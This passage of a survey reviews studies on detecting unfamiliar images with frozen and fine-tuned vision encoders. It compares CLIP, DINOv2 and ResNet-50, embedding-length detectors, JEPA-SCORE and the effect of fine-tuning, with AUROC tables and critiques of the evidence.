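The classifier in the bottom row is a linear probe trained on the same frozen features with 437 labelled clips. Pavuluri and colleagues conclude that the features contain the relevant information but the unsupervised scores do not extract it. If they are right, this is a direct example of information that is present but has little effect on distance.

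The evidence for this is weaker than the average precision suggests. The probe's AUROC is only 0.03 higher than that of nearest-neighbour distance, and with 20 positive clips each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.07. The probe's advantage is mostly at the top of the ranking. This matters to a reviewer who watches ten clips, but it is measured on very few examples. The researchers also averaged the features over each clip, which may have diluted short events. A clip can also deserve review without being unusual. If jaywalking is common in the training clips, a good measure of unfamiliarity should give it a low score.

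It is reasonable for an uncertainty score to flag a new dataset, since a different camera or city can make a model unreliable. But success at this doesn't show that the score also detects unusual events filmed by a familiar camera.

### Encoders with different blind spots

Encoders also differ in which shifts they detect. Bhuyan (2026), in *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared three frozen encoders with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. They were CLIP, which learns from images and captions, DINOv2, and a ResNet-50, an architecture that its designers trained with labels. In place of a distance, the detector uses a diffusion model fitted to the representations of the CIFAR-10 training images, which estimates how probable a new representation is. No encoder was fine-tuned. The table gives AUROC when each feature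 has been rescaled to variance 1:

| Encoder | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.977 | 0.841 | 0.907 |
| DINOv2 | 0.859 | 0.963 | 0.568 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.981 |

Each encoder is best at detecting one kind of shift, and DINOv2 is close to chance at detecting corrupted images. Bhuyan attributes this to training that makes DINOv2's features insensitive to corruption. The same insensitivity helps a classifier, which should still recognise a bird in a noisy photograph. Bhuyan did not test a masked autoencoder (MAE), so it is unknown whether MAE, which loses more accuracy than DINOv2 on corrupted images, is better at detecting them.

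DINOv2's results on new classes seem inconsistent with *Domain Feature Collapse*, where it struggled with held-out classes. One likely reason is that the studies tested different kinds of classes. Images from the web vary widely in everyday objects and animals, which CIFAR-100 contains, but much less in types of kidney tissue. The studies also used different scores and sizes of DINOv2, so the comparison is only suggestive. In both studies, though, DINOv2 did well on differences that were probably common in its pretraining images.

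The comparison does not isolate the effect of training without labels, because the three encoders differ in training data, architecture and number of outputs as well as in objective. A fair test would use supervised, joint-embedding and masked encoders of the same size, trained on the same images.

#### Combining encoders

Bhuyan combines the encoders because the kind of shift is usually unknown in advance. The method converts each encoder's score for an image into a p-value, the share of familiar images with a score at least as unusual. It then takes the smallest p-value, so an unusual score from one encoder is enough to flag the image. This gave an AUROC of at least 0.94 on all three tests above and on a fourth with textures.

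Bhuyan proves that at any threshold, the combination catches at least as many unfamiliar images as the best single encoder. But it also raises more false alarms. If three independent encoders each flag 5% of familiar images, together they flag about 14%. To keep the total at 5%, each encoder may flag only 1.7%, and at that stricter threshold the combination can catch fewer images than the best encoder would alone. Combining encoders does remove the need to know which one is best.

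The method works because different encoders' scores rank images differently. On familiar images, the rank correlations between these scores were only 0.17 to 0.39. An image that is unusual by DINOv2's score may be ordinary by CLIP's, so neither score measures unfamiliarity in general.

### The length of an embedding

Das and Chaudhari tested whether embedding length alone can reveal unfamiliar images. They trained a mid-sized vision transformer on ImageNet without labels, using PolarReg, which pushes the lengths of the training embeddings towards those of 256-dimensional Gaussian vectors. An image counts as unfamiliar if its embedding is unusually short. Because the target distribution is known before training, the threshold can be set without calibration data. For example, a threshold of about 14.8, compared with a typical length of 16, would flag about 5% of familiar images.

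They compared ImageNet validation photographs with corrupted versions and with images from other domains:

| Unfamiliar images | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Blur, standard deviation 1 pixel | 0.50 |
| Blur, standard deviation 4 pixels | 0.76 |
| Contrast reduced to 50% | 0.50 |
| Contrast reduced to 10% | 0.76 |
| Averaging over blocks of 4 × 4 pixels | 0.90 |
| Averaging over blocks of 8 × 8 pixels | 0.99 |
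| Galaxies | 0.80 |
| Aerial scenes | 0.81 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.82 |
| Abdominal CT scans | 0.91 |
| Retina scans | 0.95 |

The detector is at chance for mild blur and halved contrast. Das and Chaudhari suggest that this is because augmentation trained the encoder to ignore such changes, and the training settings support their explanation. Half of the training views were blurred by between 0.1 and 2 pixels, a range that includes a blur of 1 pixel but not 4. Most views also had their contrast changed by up to 40%, which is close to halving it. Block averaging was not among the augmentations, and the detector caught it easily. The missed blur and contrast changes are the clearest experimental counterpart to the tint in the bird photographs, because the encoder learned to ignore a property and the detector then missed changes in it. Removing blur from the augmentations and repeating the test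 would settle whether augmentation is the cause.

A short embedding can suggest that an image is unfamiliar, but it also reduces the image's distance from the training data, as Liu and colleagues define distance in their account of distance awareness. If the training embeddings have mean zero and total variance 256, a typical familiar image with an embedding of length 16 is at distance 512, while an unfamiliar image with an embedding of length 14 is closer, at 452. A detector based on cosine distance would not use length at all.

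Ambiguous images also get short embeddings, so a photograph of a half-hidden ferret can look like an image from a new domain even though ferrets are a familiar class. Embedding length is therefore useful for predicting errors, but it is a poor guide to the reason for the uncertainty. A linear classifier was right on 76.7% of all the validation photographs and on 91.8% of the tenth with the longest embeddings.

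Das and Chaudhari report no other detector on these images, so it is unclear whether length does better than nearest-neighbour distance on the same encoder. Their test also needs the projector, which public releases of pretrained models often leave out.

### Tests of JEPA-SCORE

JEPA-SCORE has rarely been tested as a detector. In the most direct test, Karin and colleagues applied it to single-cell data, and it found rare cells that distance in the embeddings missed. They are cautious about using the score more widely because their setup departs from the assumptions behind its derivation. Gene counts are sparse, training hides and resamples parts of the data, and an additional loss removes differences between laboratory batches. They therefore treat the score as relative and compare cells only with others of the same type.

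A low score means that a cell is unusual for its type, so the user has to know the type first. Applying one threshold to all cells would be unsafe, as would using the score for a cell of no known type.

Karin and colleagues compute the gradient of the score with respect to the input to identify the genes that make a cell unusual, which a distance in feature space does not automatically do. The computation needed depends heavily on the encoder. They estimate that scoring one cell with a transformer of over 100 million parameters would take about 2,000 times as much computation as with their own small network, which makes it impractical for large collections of cells.

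For photographs, the main doubt is still whether the score measures familiarity or simplicity. Generative models have the same problem, because one trained on CIFAR-10 can assign higher density to images of house numbers, which are simpler, than to new CIFAR-10 photographs. Lu and colleagues found that I-JEPA's ranking of CIFAR-10 images had a correlation of 0.49 with that of iGPT, a model that predicts images pixel by pixel. The two models learn from different data with different objectives, so the agreement suggests that part of the ranking comes from the images themselves.

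Lu and colleagues strengthened this suspicion by training iGPT on a single complicated photograph. This model ranked the test images almost exactly as the version trained on all of CIFAR-10 did, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.96 at two points in training. A ranking that can be reproduced by training on one photograph contains little information about which images were common in the training data. This experiment, like their retraining on complex images, did not include I-JEPA, so it casts doubt on JEPA-SCORE only by analogy.

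It is also unclear which images should count as rare. Park and Um compared the birds and aircraft that had low JEPA-SCOREs with the CIFAR-10 images farthest from their nearest neighbours. The second group was spread over many classes. They prefer the JEPA-SCORE list because it reflects what is rare on the web, but a user who wants to know whether a bird classifier was trained on similar photographs may prefer the nearest-neighbour list. Determining which score better detects unfamiliar images would require a set of images known to be unfamiliar.

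### What later training on labels does

Many users fine-tune a pretrained encoder on their own labels. *Domain Feature Collapse* shows how this changes detection, because the researchers tested the same DINOv2 architecture both frozen and after 75 epochs of fine-tuning as a classifier. The table gives average false-positive rates at 95% recall:

| Network and score | Held-out classes | Other domains |
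|---|---|---|
| Frozen, nearest neighbours | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| Fine-tuned, nearest neighbours | 61.9% | 25.4% |
| Fine-tuned, Mahalanobis distance | 62.5% | 18.5% |
| Fine-tuned, classifier's confidence | 65.4% | 43.0% |

Fine-tuning made new classes easier to detect, but it made inputs from other domains much harder to detect. The network learns from labels which differences between classes matter, and those differences also help it detect a new class. But training on labels doesn't reward it for keeping the features that distinguish satellite images in general from handwritten digits.

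The paper's theorem makes a stronger claim. It assumes that the features identifying the domain are independent of those identifying the class, and that training minimises

$$I(x; z) - \beta\, I(z; y)$$

where $z$ is the representation, $y$ the label and $\beta$ a positive constant. The first term charges the network for all the information it keeps, while the second rewards information about the label. Domain information costs something and earns nothing, so the best representation that still determines the label contains none of it.

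Ordinary training does not explicitly penalise keeping information, and the fine-tuned networks did not lose all information about the domain. If they had, Mahalanobis distance could not have separated other domains with an AUROC of 0.934. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure this information directly, and that a network could keep a lot of it and still detect badly if the detector used it poorly. Some of the decline in detection could therefore come from changes in the distances rather than from lost information. A probe trained to recognise the domain from the fine-tuned features would help to separate these two causes.

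The loss of domain features also affects less distant domains. ReAct, a detector that clips unusually large activations, had a false-positive rate of 41.0% on chest X-rays when used with a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on colon tissue. Nearest-neighbour distance on frozen DINOv2 features had a rate of 0.1%.

The paper cites a network trained from scratch with a supervised contrastive loss as evidence that adding a label-free loss would not solve the problem. That network had a false-positive rate of 32.9% on other domains. However, a supervised contrastive loss uses labels to pull images of the same class together, which trains the network to discard information unrelated to class. The experiment therefore does not test the effect of adding a label-free loss to training with labels.

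#### Keeping both sets of features

*Domain Feature Collapse* proposes keeping a frozen copy of the encoder as a remedy. The detector first compares a new image with the training images in the frozen features. If the image lies farther away than 99% of the training images do, the detector rejects it as coming from another domain. Otherwise, it scores the image in the fine-tuned features. With nearest neighbours at both stages, the false-positive rate was 3.2% for other domains and 65.2% for held-out classes, so the method restored nearly all of the detector's ability to reject images from other domains, with only a small drawback.

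The filter depends on clean training data. The rock dataset includes a photograph of a marble countertop, and outliers like it pushed the rejection threshold so high that the false-positive rate for a fine-tuned ResNet-50 was 52.5% on other domains. Setting the threshold to accept 98% of the training images instead of 99% reduced this to 27.9%. Even at its best, the combined detector remains poor at recognising new classes, because neither of the two sets of features it combines is good at this.

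#### Tighter classes

Some classifiers are trained with an additional loss that compresses each class. In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) tested one such loss, CenterLoss, which pulls the features of every image towards the centre of its class. The network was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 labels, with no self-supervised pretraining. The detector combined Mahalanobis distance with two other signals.

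When CenterLoss was added, accuracy rose from 93.1% to 93.4%, but the average AUROC over three unfamiliar datasets fell from 0.948 to 0.937. Ray suggests that overly tight clusters distort the covariance matrix used to compute Mahalanobis distance, or make it harder to detect inputs that fall between classes.

The effect is small, and each figure comes from a single run. The AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.0085 over five runs with CenterLoss, so a gap of 0.012 could be partly chance. The detector had also trained on house numbers and random noise, and two of the three test sets contained different images of these same kinds. The third contained CIFAR-100 classes that the detector had never seen, and its AUROC there was 0.908 without CenterLoss and 0.896 with it. This difference is in the same direction, but more runs are needed to establish the effect.

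The choice of distance can greatly affect the score. In Ray's baselines, Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.679 on the features of one standard classifier, while nearest-neighbour distance had 0.897. But Mahalanobis distance did better than nearest-neighbour distance on other domains for the fine-tuned DINOv2 models in *Domain Feature Collapse*. A low score with one distance is therefore weak evidence that the features have lost the relevant information.

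### Do rank and uniformity predict detection?

None of the detection experiments above includes both effective rank and AUROC for a set of comparable encoders. Das and Chaudhari come closest, since they measure both the spread of embeddings and the detection of unfamiliar images. But their participation ratios are for networks trained on Tiny-ImageNet, and their AUROC values are for a single network trained on ImageNet, so we can't tell from these results whether AUROC changes with participation ratio.

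Sohn and colleagues provide more direct evidence on uniformity. In a controlled experiment, they increased the batch size, which made the embeddings more uniform but made detection from them worse. This suggests that spreading embeddings more evenly doesn't help detection, though larger batches may also affect training in other ways.

Bhuyan looked for other measures that predict how well a model detects unfamiliar images without needing any such images. One is how much of the variation in log-density among familiar images is explained by their class. Across six models, its rank correlation with AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 0.77. The other is how far the average log-density falls when familiar images are blurred or made noisy. It ranked the six models in the same order as their AUROC on corrupted images.

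These correlations rest on very little data, because the six models are only three encoders, each with and without rescaled features, and the two versions of an encoder behave much alike. The corruption measure is also nearly a small version of the test it predicts. Bhuyan expects encoders with little class structure to be better at detecting house numbers, but the rank correlation in the published figures is 0.2 in the opposite direction.

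Comparing the original and rescaled features is a controlled test, because dividing each feature by its standard deviation evens out the variances without losing information. Rescaling raised the ResNet-50's AUROC from 0.926 to 0.981 on corrupted images and from 0.697 to 0.770 on CIFAR-100, but barely changed DINOv2's results. It changes every log-density by the same constant, so an exact density estimate would rank the images the same before and after. The improvement must therefore come from how well the diffusion model fits the rescaled features. A more even spectrum can help a detector even though the features hold no more information about the input.

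To find out whether dimensional collapse itself harms detection, researchers would have to vary it during pretraining and hold everything else fixed. U-MAE makes this possible because changing the weight of its uniformity term changes the effective rank of a masked autoencoder's features. The U-MAE paper reports classification accuracy at several weights, but it does not use the same detector at each weight to measure the distance from the training data to a fixed set of unfamiliar images.
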